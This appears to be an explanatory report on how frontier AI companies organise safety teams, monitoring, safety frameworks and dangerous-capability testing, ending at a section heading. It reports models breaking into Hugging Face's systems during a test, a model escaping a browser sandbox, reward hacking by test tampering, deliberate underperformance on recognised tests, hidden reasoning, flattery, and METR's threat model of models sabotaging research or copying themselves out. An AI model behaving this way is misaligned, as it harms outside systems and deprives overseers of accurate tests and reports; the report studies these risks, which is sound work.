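# Safety teams, formal testing and independent review at frontier AI companies: what they do and what is known of their effects

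## How a frontier model is made and where safety work enters

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. It can hold a conversation, write and repair software, solve mathematical problems and, with the right tools, operate a computer on its own. Few companies can afford to build one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The best-known builders are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Safety work at these companies is the effort to find out what harm a model could do and prevent it.

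The harm can come from misuse, where the model helps someone who wants to do harm, or from misalignment, where the model acts against its developer's intentions without being asked to. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it needed protection against both before it could release its GPT-6 Astra model. It had to stop malicious people from using Astra to attack well-defended computer systems, and it had to detect and contain harmful actions the model might take without a malicious user.

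Some cases look like both misuse and misalignment. Suppose a user gives an AI agent (a model set up to carry out long tasks with tools) a harmless job, and the agent breaks into another firm's server to finish it sooner. This is misalignment, because the user didn't want a break-in. If an employee of the AI company uses the model against a personal enemy, that is misuse, even if the model has no outside users yet. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Banning an account stops a criminal customer, but it doesn't help when a model oversteps during its own training, because there is no customer to ban.

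### From raw data to a trained model

Astra is a convenient model to follow because OpenAI published several accounts of its development in the weeks before releasing it in September 2026. In these accounts OpenAI describes its own conduct, and most of the figures come from its own tests.

Developers first gather an immense number of examples from across the internet, then sort and clean them. Safety staff can step in at this stage by removing material that would teach a model dangerous things. OpenAI's public summary of Astra's training content lists safety filtering alongside the routine steps of quality filtering and removing duplicates. But much of the cybersecurity knowledge that helps an attacker also helps a programmer fix a bug, so a company that wants to sell a coding model cannot filter it all out.

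In pretraining, the developer runs the model through billions or trillions of these examples, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but little training in how to behave. Engineers save versions called checkpoints along the way. Safety staff can test a checkpoint to see how dangerous skills are developing while there is still time to prepare. Outsiders sometimes get access to early checkpoints too. OpenAI has supported such testing since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

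Post-training turns the base model into something people can use, mainly through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers alternate between this training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

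Much of a model's behaviour develops at this stage. Safety staff train the model to refuse certain requests and to stay within the limits of a task. They also oversee the scoring, because careless scoring can teach the model the wrong behaviour. If a grading program checks only whether software passes its tests, a model that tampers with the tests scores as well as one that repairs the software, and training reinforces the tampering. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour partly to more careful and consistent grading, and partly to changes it made as early as pretraining.

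During reinforcement learning on hard tasks, the model runs code and uses tools, so training and testing can themselves cause damage. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test in July 2026. Astra was not involved, but the breach changed how OpenAI trained it. OpenAI paused for two weeks reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring.

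OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the new monitoring works. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model writes in. When a detector finds something suspicious, it passes the case to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams together. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

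OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the runs it covers. The company also conceded that its earlier monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and left out some training and other runs in which models used tools.

### Use inside the company

Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, often before any public release. Employees may have the model write code or help with research on the next model, and may give it access to systems that customers can't reach. Safety staff can restrict this access, monitor how the model uses it and test the model on likely tasks beforehand. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI found that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison does little to establish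 how much misbehaviour a company should accept.

A company's safety framework is a published policy that sets out which capabilities count as dangerous and what the company says it will do when a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and in 2025 twelve companies published or updated such a policy. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy.

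The working part of a framework is the threshold: the level of a dangerous capability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or stop. OpenAI's framework has a High and a Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model is at Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit flaws unknown to the defenders ("zero-days"), of every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
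- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On August 7, 2026, weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules and extended monitoring to every use in which the model acted as an agent. The threshold therefore affected work inside the company first, before OpenAI had firm evidence that Astra had met it. Later, in tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a web browser's protected environment and ran commands on the computer behind it, and on September 1 OpenAI declared the threshold met.

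### Release and afterwards

Before release, developers build the model into a larger system with an interface, filters and controls on who may use what. A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits harm, such as these filters and controls or the refusals the model learned in training. Companies use several because each one sometimes fails. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyberattack jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI relies on separate filters and later investigation to catch the requests that get past the refusals.

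OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. The company acknowledged that this would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix security flaws in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The public learns about most of these tests from a system card, the document in which a company reports a model's tests and safeguards, usually at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.8 covers chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and high-stakes misalignment. Its main conclusion was that Opus 4.8 did not go beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic reasoned in much the same way two months later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. This is sensible, but it makes the conclusion depend on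 the assessment of the earlier model. Companies write these documents themselves and can give few details of how they reached the results, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* pointed out.

After release, safety staff look for abuse, investigate incidents and repair safeguards that users have broken. For Astra, OpenAI extended its internal monitoring to customers. If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before the model continues. Part of this monitoring depends on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI has conceded that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Developers also keep adjusting models after release, so the results in a system card slowly go out of date. Much of this work is not possible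 with open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall them and users can run them without monitoring.

### What a test before release misses

For years, companies and outside testers put most of their testing effort into the weeks before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that this habit comes from ordinary consumer products. Crash tests make sense because cars endanger people mainly once somebody drives them, but a powerful model can endanger the public before its developer releases it.

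METR described three ways a model could cause harm before its release. A thief could steal the weights, and would still have them if the company halted training or withdrew the product. Employees could misuse a model that no outsider knows exists. A misaligned model in internal use could sabotage research, copy itself to outside computers or persuade people to help it. If a company tests a model only just before release, any of these could already have happened in the preceding months. METR considered such tests probably necessary, but it also wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, and to adopt better security, more monitoring and more disclosure.

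When METR wrote this in January 2025, the third route was largely theoretical. The Hugging Face breach has since shown that a model can do real harm outside the company before its release, though the breach happened during a test and did not involve the more elaborate scheming that METR described. Early test results can also become outdated because the model keeps changing. A reassuring result in June may no longer hold for the version that employees use in August. This is a reason to test repeatedly, which makes the work more expensive.

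Holding back a public release protects against misuse by customers, but it doesn't protect against a model that misbehaves inside the company, and it prolongs the secrecy that METR complained of. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay, argues against such delays unless the company also delays development and internal use. It cites Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had by then kept from the public for four months.

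Companies have been slow to extend their safety policies to models used internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of internal deployment, recommended that safety frameworks cover it explicitly, with tests for scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own aims) before staff begin to use a model. Yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, applies to models it has released and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally. OpenAI's measures of August 2026 went further, but they rely heavily on monitoring, which catches misbehaviour once it is under way. An assessment before internal use could keep a model away from sensitive systems from the start.

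### What critics ask for

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) collects the main complaints. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, had seven experts grade nine AI companies in the summer of 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+. Three demands that other critics of the industry also make recur in the recommendations.

*Dedicated expertise* means people whose main job is to find and reduce the risks of a company's models. The institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team and told it to build a substantial one.

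*Formal tests* follow a fixed protocol, and the company must act on their results. The institute's reviewers objected that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to the decision to release a model, and asked OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make their thresholds measurable.

*Independent review* is examination by someone the company does not control. The institute recommended an independent audit for Google DeepMind and asked Meta to establish ways to audit its safety framework.

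Each demand raises two questions: what exactly does it mean, and what does it change? The first matters because it is unclear whether an engineer who spends half the week on filters counts as a safety team, and a reviewer may depend on the company for money or access. NPR reported that the heads of several leading companies signed a voluntary pledge in September 2026 to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledge's meaning depends largely on how "independent" is defined.

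The second question is whether this work makes models less dangerous, whether it makes them less capable or delays their release, and how large these effects are. This question is harder to answer than the first because companies that invest in safety teams, formal testing or independent review tend to invest in the others too, and no one can compare a model with the same model built without them.

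## What a dedicated safety team is

Whether an engineer who spends half the week on filters counts as a dedicated safety team depends mainly on four conditions of the engineer's work.

Members of a dedicated safety team have specialist knowledge that a good software engineer usually lacks, such as how an attacker gets from one compromised computer to the rest of a network, or which step in growing a pathogen most amateurs fail at. Without this knowledge, a tester can't tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds dangerous.

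A dedicated safety team has *protected time*, meaning that a manager with a deadline can't move the team onto product work. Safety work is easy to postpone because usually nothing breaks on the day somebody skips it. The engineer with the filters fails this condition if product work fills the week before each launch, when the filters need the most attention.

A dedicated safety team has a budget to hire people and its own computing power, so it doesn't have to request any from the people whose model it is testing. Running a large model through thousands of test tasks takes the same scarce chips that the company uses to train and sell models.

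A dedicated safety team formally reports its findings to whoever approves a release, at a fixed point before the approval, and that person has to respond to them. This does not give the team a veto, and whether it should have one is a question about decision rights.

Size is not one of the four conditions, because twenty people with their own chips and a chance to be heard before each launch can do more than a hundred people without them. A team that meets all four conditions can still do poor work.

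### The jobs inside a team

Suppose a company has nearly finished a coding agent, and someone worries that a petty criminal could use it to shut down a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. Dealing with this worry takes six kinds of work.

Threat modelling comes first. A specialist works out the steps of such an attack, which of them the criminal couldn't manage alone, and which the agent could do for him. The specialist writes this up as a scenario, which the rest of the team needs in order to know what to look for. The company can also derive a threshold for its safety framework from the scenario.

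Capability testers turn the scenario into tasks. They might build a practice network that resembles a hospital's and see how far the agent gets with good tools and without its usual refusals, since a determined criminal may get around the refusals. They score the results and judge whether the model has reached the threshold.

Alignment researchers worry that the agent might break into the hospital's network without any criminal involved. They study how training produces such behaviour, and some look for its causes inside the model (interpretability). They produce training methods, further tests and published research, and sometimes find mistakes in the company's own training. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of some released models, which is risky because a model penalised for what it writes in its reasoning may learn to hide that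 reasoning. OpenAI corrected the scoring and reported no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor.

Safeguards engineers build filters, train the agent to refuse harmful requests and set the rules on who may use its riskier abilities. Red teamers then try to break this software. Monitoring staff look for criminals who get past these safeguards, and produce alerts and case files. The monitor for OpenAI's internal coding agents, for instance, reads whole conversations, including the commands the agents run and their output.

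Incident responders take over after the alert. They may close the account, switch off a tool, withdraw the model or warn the hospital. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after finding that it flattered users too much. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute that it has a named incident commander and staff on duty around the clock, and that it has tested switching back to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours. Good responders also record what went wrong, which the threat modellers need to know for their next scenario.

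At a small company, one person may do several of these jobs, but problems arise if any of them is left undone. For example, a company that employs only safeguards engineers has nobody to specify what the safeguards should stop.

### What the companies disclose

For its 2026 index, the institute asked nine companies to name any teams that work mainly on technical safety research, describe what each team does, and give its approximate number of full-time technical staff. Five returned the survey.

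| Company | Teams it named | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards, "and more" | No number |
| OpenAI | Safety Systems and Alignment, with eight sub-teams or projects | No number |
| Meta | A preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team; an AI security team | No number |
| Z.ai | Safety Center | 10+ |
| Google DeepMind | No answer to this question | No number |
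| xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | Did not return the survey | No number |

OpenAI's eight entries cover most of the research that safety teams do: preparedness, tests of dangerous capabilities, tests of alignment, two kinds of interpretability, oversight and control, preventing scheming, and using AI to automate alignment research. Z.ai described its Safety Center as working on immediate product safety, such as filters and resistance to jailbreaks, and did not mention longer-term research.

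A company that didn't answer may still have a safety team. The institute also counted each company's publications on technical safety from 2023 to May 2026. Google DeepMind had 40, compared with 46 for Anthropic and 28 for OpenAI, and a company can't produce those without specialists. Alibaba Cloud had four, and the institute credited it with one safety group for its Qwen models and another for security. xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had none, although Z.ai does have a team. Publication counts miss staff who build filters but don't write papers.

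The one number in the table is also less reliable than it looks. In the Future of Life Institute's previous survey, published in December 2025, Z.ai reported 20 to 30 people across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams. It may have lost half its safety staff between the surveys, but more likely it changed whom it counted. Post-training staff make a model useful as well as safe, so counting them makes the reported safety team much larger.

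Estimates by outsiders have the same problem. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, according to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*. About 200 of them were at OpenAI. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which counts technical staff in the field, put OpenAI at 15 and Google DeepMind at 30. A few months of hiring can't explain a thirteenfold difference at OpenAI, so the two counts must use different definitions. A percentage that depends so much on the definition is a poor basis for ranking companies.

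Two people familiar with xAI told The Washington Post that the company's AI safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams (*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*).

### The dispute at xAI

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without publishing a safety report. It published a model card, a short form of system card, in August, after the public had been using the model for weeks. Shortly after Grok 4's release, an xAI employee advertised on X for engineers to join the safety team "urgently".

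Seven months later, most of the people who did this work were gone. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, announced his departure in February 2026. The same week, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, reorganised the company into four areas: the Grok chatbot and its voice product, coding, images and video, and a project to imitate whole companies with software. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reported that he told staff "what matters is velocity and acceleration".

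Two former employees then spoke anonymously to The Verge for Field's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (2026). One called safety "a dead org at xAI". He said the company had let its safety team go and did little to review its models beyond basic filters for material such as images of child sexual abuse. He added that many release decisions were made in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. The other said that engineers put changes straight into the live product, for a long time without any human review, and that Musk saw safety as a form of censorship.

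The quotations come from only two anonymous former employees, who may have grudges. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* and a similar article in Futurism rely on the same interviews, so they don't independently confirm the claims. But the organisation chart Musk published shows no safety team, and he didn't claim there was one when he responded to the quotations.

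Elon Musk replied to a post on X by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that "everyone's job is safety" at xAI, and contrasted this with a "fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He said that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety team either and make the safest car and the safest rocket, and that NASA trusts SpaceX's Dragon capsule most to fly its astronauts. Mowshowitz recounts the reply in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*.

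Laid out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. The people who build a product have the most control over how safe it is.
2. A separate safety department has no power, and exists to reassure outsiders.
3. Tesla and SpaceX have no such department, and their products are the safest of their kind.
4. What works for cars and rockets also works for AI models.
5. Therefore xAI is better off without a safety department.

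Musk didn't state the fourth step, but he needs it to get from cars to chatbots.

The first step is largely right, because the engineers who choose the training data and score the model's attempts determine much of how it behaves. That is a good reason to give engineers responsibility for safety, but not to do without specialists. Mowshowitz points out that security, quality and legal compliance are also everyone's job in some sense, yet companies still employ people who work on nothing else. Musk's reply also ignored the complaint about unreviewed changes. If safety were part of every engineer's job at xAI, one would expect engineers to review each other's changes before they go live.

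The second step is odd coming from Musk, who could have given xAI's safety department power if it had none. Norman Mu, who led xAI's safety work on post-training and reasoning, left in the same week. His farewell post credited the team with the company's first risk management framework, its first model cards and several rounds of safety training. The framework and model cards might count as reassurance for outsiders, but safety training changes the model, so the team's work was not entirely for show.

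### Cars and rockets

Mowshowitz calls Musk's statements about Tesla and SpaceX false. His evidence on Tesla is weak because he points to its Environmental, Health and Safety team, and departments with that name mostly deal with worker injuries and pollution. Tesla's crash lab, which the company has shown in its own videos, is a better example. Engineers there crash cars and study data from real accidents to protect passengers better. They are safety specialists, whatever Tesla calls their department. At SpaceX, Mowshowitz names a flight safety team and a mission assurance team, both close to what Musk says the company lacks.

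It is hard to say whether Tesla makes the safest car. Mowshowitz asked four chatbots, and three picked Mazda and one picked Volvo, but their answers don't settle the question. Musk could cite better evidence, since several Tesla models have earned five stars, the top rating, in crash tests by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. But Tesla doesn't control NHTSA, which follows a fixed protocol in those tests. NHTSA also acts when a car on the road turns out to be dangerous. In December 2023, after NHTSA had investigated crashes involving the Autopilot driver-assistance system, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add safeguards.

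SpaceX's record depends even more on outsiders. NASA certified Dragon for regular flights with astronauts in November 2020, after years of review, an uncrewed flight to the space station, an in-flight test of the escape system and a trial flight with two astronauts. After a Dragon capsule exploded during a ground test in April 2019, NASA took part in the investigation, and SpaceX changed the design before anyone flew in it. The Federal Aviation Administration separately licenses the company's launches to protect the public on the ground. NASA trusts Dragon because of NASA's own review, and Musk offers that trust as evidence that a company can do without a safety team.

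Tesla and SpaceX both have safety specialists and answer to demanding outside examiners, so neither company shows that making safety "everyone's job" works on its own. Nobody can say how safe Tesla's cars or SpaceX's rockets would be without the regulators and NASA. xAI dropped its specialists, and no American agency certifies frontier models the way NASA certified SpaceX's Dragon spacecraft.

The comparison between AI models and cars or rockets is also weak. A car crash or rocket explosion is obvious, and the wreckage helps engineers find the cause. A model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon may leave no trace until somebody uses it. A conscientious xAI engineer could still miss it, because recognising it takes a biologist.

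Musk seems to accept that the people who build AI models shouldn't be the only ones to judge them. Fortune's *Elon Musk says rival AI labs should peer review frontier models* (2026) reported his July 2026 proposal that rival companies examine one another's frontier models before release and hold a call every few weeks about safety and security. xAI would need someone to join those calls and examine the rivals' models, and that person would need much the same skills and time as a member of a safety team.

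### Do separate teams lose touch?

Apart from the Tesla example, there are several arguments against separate teams. A team that sits apart from the engineers may hear about a new feature only when it is nearly finished and changes are harder to make. It may also test a model that the engineers keep changing. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final round of safety tests, and that the summary in the model card didn't mention them. Engineers may also stop thinking about risks if they see safety as another department's job. When the two sides disagree, the pressure to earn revenue and launch on time favours the product side.

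At X, the social network that Musk also owns, safety teams repeatedly warned management that the company's AI tools could let users make sexual images of children and celebrities, The Washington Post reported. Users went on to make such images in large numbers with Grok. The safety teams lacked the power to act on their own warnings. This supports Musk's view that safety departments can be powerless, but it is a weak reason to abolish them, because management might not have received the warnings without them.

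OpenAI offers a better test, because it has repeatedly broken up safety teams and moved their members elsewhere. The best known of these teams is Superalignment, which it set up in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who then sat on the board, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike. On paper, it met all four conditions.

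Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported soon afterwards, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never provided the promised share.

OpenAI said it wanted to integrate the group more deeply across its research. This is the argument about losing touch, and it has some merit. Superalignment's main project was to build an AI system that could do alignment research itself, and OpenAI's list of sub-teams in 2026 still includes one for automating alignment, so the work survived in some form. But Leike's complaint was about computing power, and integration doesn't obviously help with that. Researchers who can't get computing power despite a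 public promise of 20% won't find it easier in a larger department with no such promise. The survey didn't ask about computing budgets, so OpenAI's answers don't show whether the present teams fare better.

In October 2024 OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised it on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most work. Miles Brundage, who led the team, left to do research with more freedom to publish, and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready. OpenAI moved the rest of the team to other groups. The argument for integration is weaker here than for Superalignment, because people who judge the company as a whole need some distance from its parts, while researchers can study oversight inside a product group.

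A third team, Mission Alignment, lasted from September 2024 to February 2026. OpenAI then reassigned its six or seven members, made its leader, Josh Achiam, the company's "chief futurist", and described the change as routine reorganisation. Despite its name, the team mainly explained OpenAI's mission to employees and the public. It didn't test models or build safeguards, so it wasn't a dedicated safety team in the sense used here, and its end is weak evidence about how safe OpenAI's models are.

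OpenAI may have lost a lot by breaking up the first two teams, but it reassigned most of the remaining people within the company, which still had other safety specialists. xAI instead let its specialists go, and OpenAI's reasons for reorganising don't justify that.

### Two hard cases

A company could have 200 expert safety researchers who have their own chips and can't be moved to product work, but who learn about each new model only when it is announced publicly. This group fails the fourth condition and is a research department rather than a dedicated safety team, because its findings come too late to affect launch decisions. Its papers may still be valuable, and other companies may use them.

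Suppose instead that the head of the 200 presents their findings before every launch, and the chief executive answers them in writing but launches anyway. This group counts as a dedicated safety team because it has a recognised route to the person who decides, which is all the definition requires. If the chief executive overrules it every time, the problem is how the company makes decisions, and hiring more researchers won't fix that.

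The opposite case is an engineer who can stop any release but has only half a day a week for safety. She has more power than most safety teams, but only about 26 working days a year to use it. Two companies in the institute's 2026 survey reported giving an outside evaluator more than two weeks of continuous access to a single model before release, and that evaluator was one of several groups testing it. The engineer can't test a model that thoroughly, so she has to rely on what the product staff tell her about their own model. She will probably approve nearly everything, because it is hard to delay a launch over a suspicion she has had no time to check.

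She isn't a dedicated safety team, and a company that presents her as one is claiming more than it has. Her veto is still worth keeping, because it would become useful as soon as the company gave her the time, colleagues and computing power to find out what she is approving.

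## Formal tests of dangerous capabilities

The engineer with the veto might spend her half day typing questions into the new model. Suppose she asks how to break into a hospital's network and gets an alarming answer. She can't tell how much it matters, because a criminal might find the same advice with a search engine, or the advice might fail on a real network. If the model refuses, a more persistent user might still get an answer. And because nobody agreed beforehand on which results would delay the launch, her colleagues can explain away whatever she finds.

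A formal test of a dangerous capability deals with these problems in five steps:

1. The testers state a threat, such as the threat modeller's scenario of a petty criminal who attacks a hospital.
2. They choose a task that stands in for the threat, such as a break-in on a practice network.
3. They decide how much elicitation the test needs, meaning how hard they must try to bring out the most the model can do.
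4. They fix a scoring rule and a threshold before they see any results. They might count the agent as dangerous if it reaches the patient records in three of ten attempts without human help.
5. The company commits itself to a decision for each outcome, for example that it won't release an agent above the threshold without stronger safeguards.

A failure at any step can spoil the test. An agent's perfect score on an undefended practice network is weak evidence that it could breach a hospital with a competent security team, and a company that sets its threshold after seeing the score can choose one the model doesn't reach. Informal trials are still useful, because people have to notice a danger before they can write a test for it.

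Good evaluations sometimes leave out a step on purpose. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) examined whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's own AI research. It used five tasks, including a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. But METR said it did not intend to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. The evaluation lacked the fifth step because its results could inform a decision at Anthropic but did not automatically lead to one.

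### How hard the testers have to try

A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the tester wrote a poor prompt or did not provide a tool it needed. Testers therefore improve the prompts, supply software, allow repeated attempts and sometimes train the model further on similar tasks. They also try to prevent refusals. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version alongside the final one, access to the model's raw chain of thought, and a guide to running it with the Codex software.

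How much effort a test requires depends on the threat identified in the first step. An amateur with a paid subscription will write clumsy prompts and face the company's filters. A government laboratory that has stolen the weights can remove the model's refusals and train it on the laboratory's own data. A test that is thorough enough for the amateur may badly underestimate what the laboratory could do.

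Most elicitation mistakes, such as poor prompts and missing tools, lower a model's score and make it look safer than it is. A model may also deliberately underperform if it recognises the test. A low score should therefore come with a description of how hard the testers tried, and it is weaker evidence of safety if they had only a short period of access. METR had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 and called its evaluation preliminary.

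### Two thresholds for one model

According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, the model had reached the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, but not the higher one, CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with only basic technical training to make and use known weapons. CB-2 covers novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. The people who might make those are more skilled and better funded, so the two thresholds need different evidence.

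The history of the lower finding begins in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic tested under an earlier version of its policy that called the two levels ASL-3 and ASL-4 (for "AI Safety Level"). People tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon with and without the model, and experts did red teaming. The model also worked through long virology tasks, answered virology questions that combined text and images, and tried to get around the screening that companies apply to DNA orders. Other tests covered general laboratory knowledge, creative biology and short computational problems.

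The planning trial bears most directly on the lower threshold because it measures how much the model helps a person. Participants with Opus 4 produced plans that scored about 2.5 times as high as those of people who had only the internet. The knowledge tests are weaker evidence. A model that can't answer questions about virology can hardly teach an amateur, but one that answers them all may still be poor at guiding laboratory work. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out help at the lower level, though it did not claim to have shown that Opus 4 was dangerous, and it released the model with the stronger safeguards. The finding on Opus 5.5 is no great surprise, since a model 16 months newer is unlikely to help amateurs less.

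The higher threshold is much harder to test, because nobody can responsibly ask experts to make a new pathogen with a model's help and count how many succeed. For Opus 4, Anthropic ran a separate round of expert red teaming for this threshold, and the tests of creative and computational biology are also more relevant to it than a quiz is. But the experts have to judge whether an idea is new, whether it would work, and whether a skilled team would have thought of it anyway, and two competent virologists could disagree on all three.

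Applying the thresholds also requires judgement. They don't define "significantly help" with a number, so someone has to decide whether plans that score 2.5 times as high count as significant help. Judgement is also needed when Anthropic relies on comparisons between its models, as it did for Claude Opus 5, because a model can be weaker than another overall and still be stronger in virology.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was right to release that model under its ASL-3 safeguards, but that the process behind the decision "is breaking down" and was not on track to reliably get the right answer on Opus 5. It is sensible to judge the process separately from the decision, because a company can make several correct decisions in a row with a method that will fail on a more capable model.

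Anthropic's findings affect its products. By September 2026, the company was releasing its most capable model in two forms. The one for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, had additional safeguards that blocked certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

### What a trial with novices can exclude

The planning trial with Opus 4 was an uplift trial, which compares people who have access to a model with similar people who don't. Most public uplift trials in biology have tested only planning on paper or finding information. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory.

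The study's 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet only. The tasks modelled the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick out the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The assessors didn't know which group a participant was in.

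The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people would complete the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with a model did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without one (6.6%).

This null result rules out a very large effect, such as a tenfold increase in novices' chance of finishing. But so few people finished in either group that the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even if ten people with a model had finished, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from such a low completion rate.

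Hong and colleagues also combined all five of their tasks (the three in the core sequence, plus handling a pipette and measuring RNA) in one statistical analysis. They estimated that access to an AI model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so access could also have reduced success. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less confidence than the main result. Still, it fits with other signs of modest help. In cell culture, 68.8% of those with a model succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps.

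The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents for the assembly task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to think less of the models' help, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

The trial tested novices working alone for eight weeks with models from mid-2025. It does not show what an expert could have done with the same models, because part of the novices' difficulty was getting accurate answers out of them. This is a strength of the design for assessing the threat from a lone amateur, who would have the same difficulty. The trial also does not show what an amateur could do with a model from late 2026, or with a year instead of eight weeks.

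Anthropic's planning trial and this laboratory trial used models from about the same time, but the estimated benefit was much larger in the planning trial. The size of the gap means little, because one trial measured the quality of a plan and the other measured the chance of completing a task. Still, the smaller benefit in the laboratory supports the warning by Hong and colleagues that results on a computer don't carry over directly to a laboratory.

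Under the definition above, the trial by Hong and colleagues lacks only a threshold and a decision. A company could add both by announcing beforehand that it would strengthen its safeguards if a model doubled the completion rate. It would then have to recruit about 600 novices, run laboratory sessions with them over a summer and wait for the analysis. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after their last session, and by then companies had already replaced the models used in the trial.

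### How a scoring rule can decide the answer

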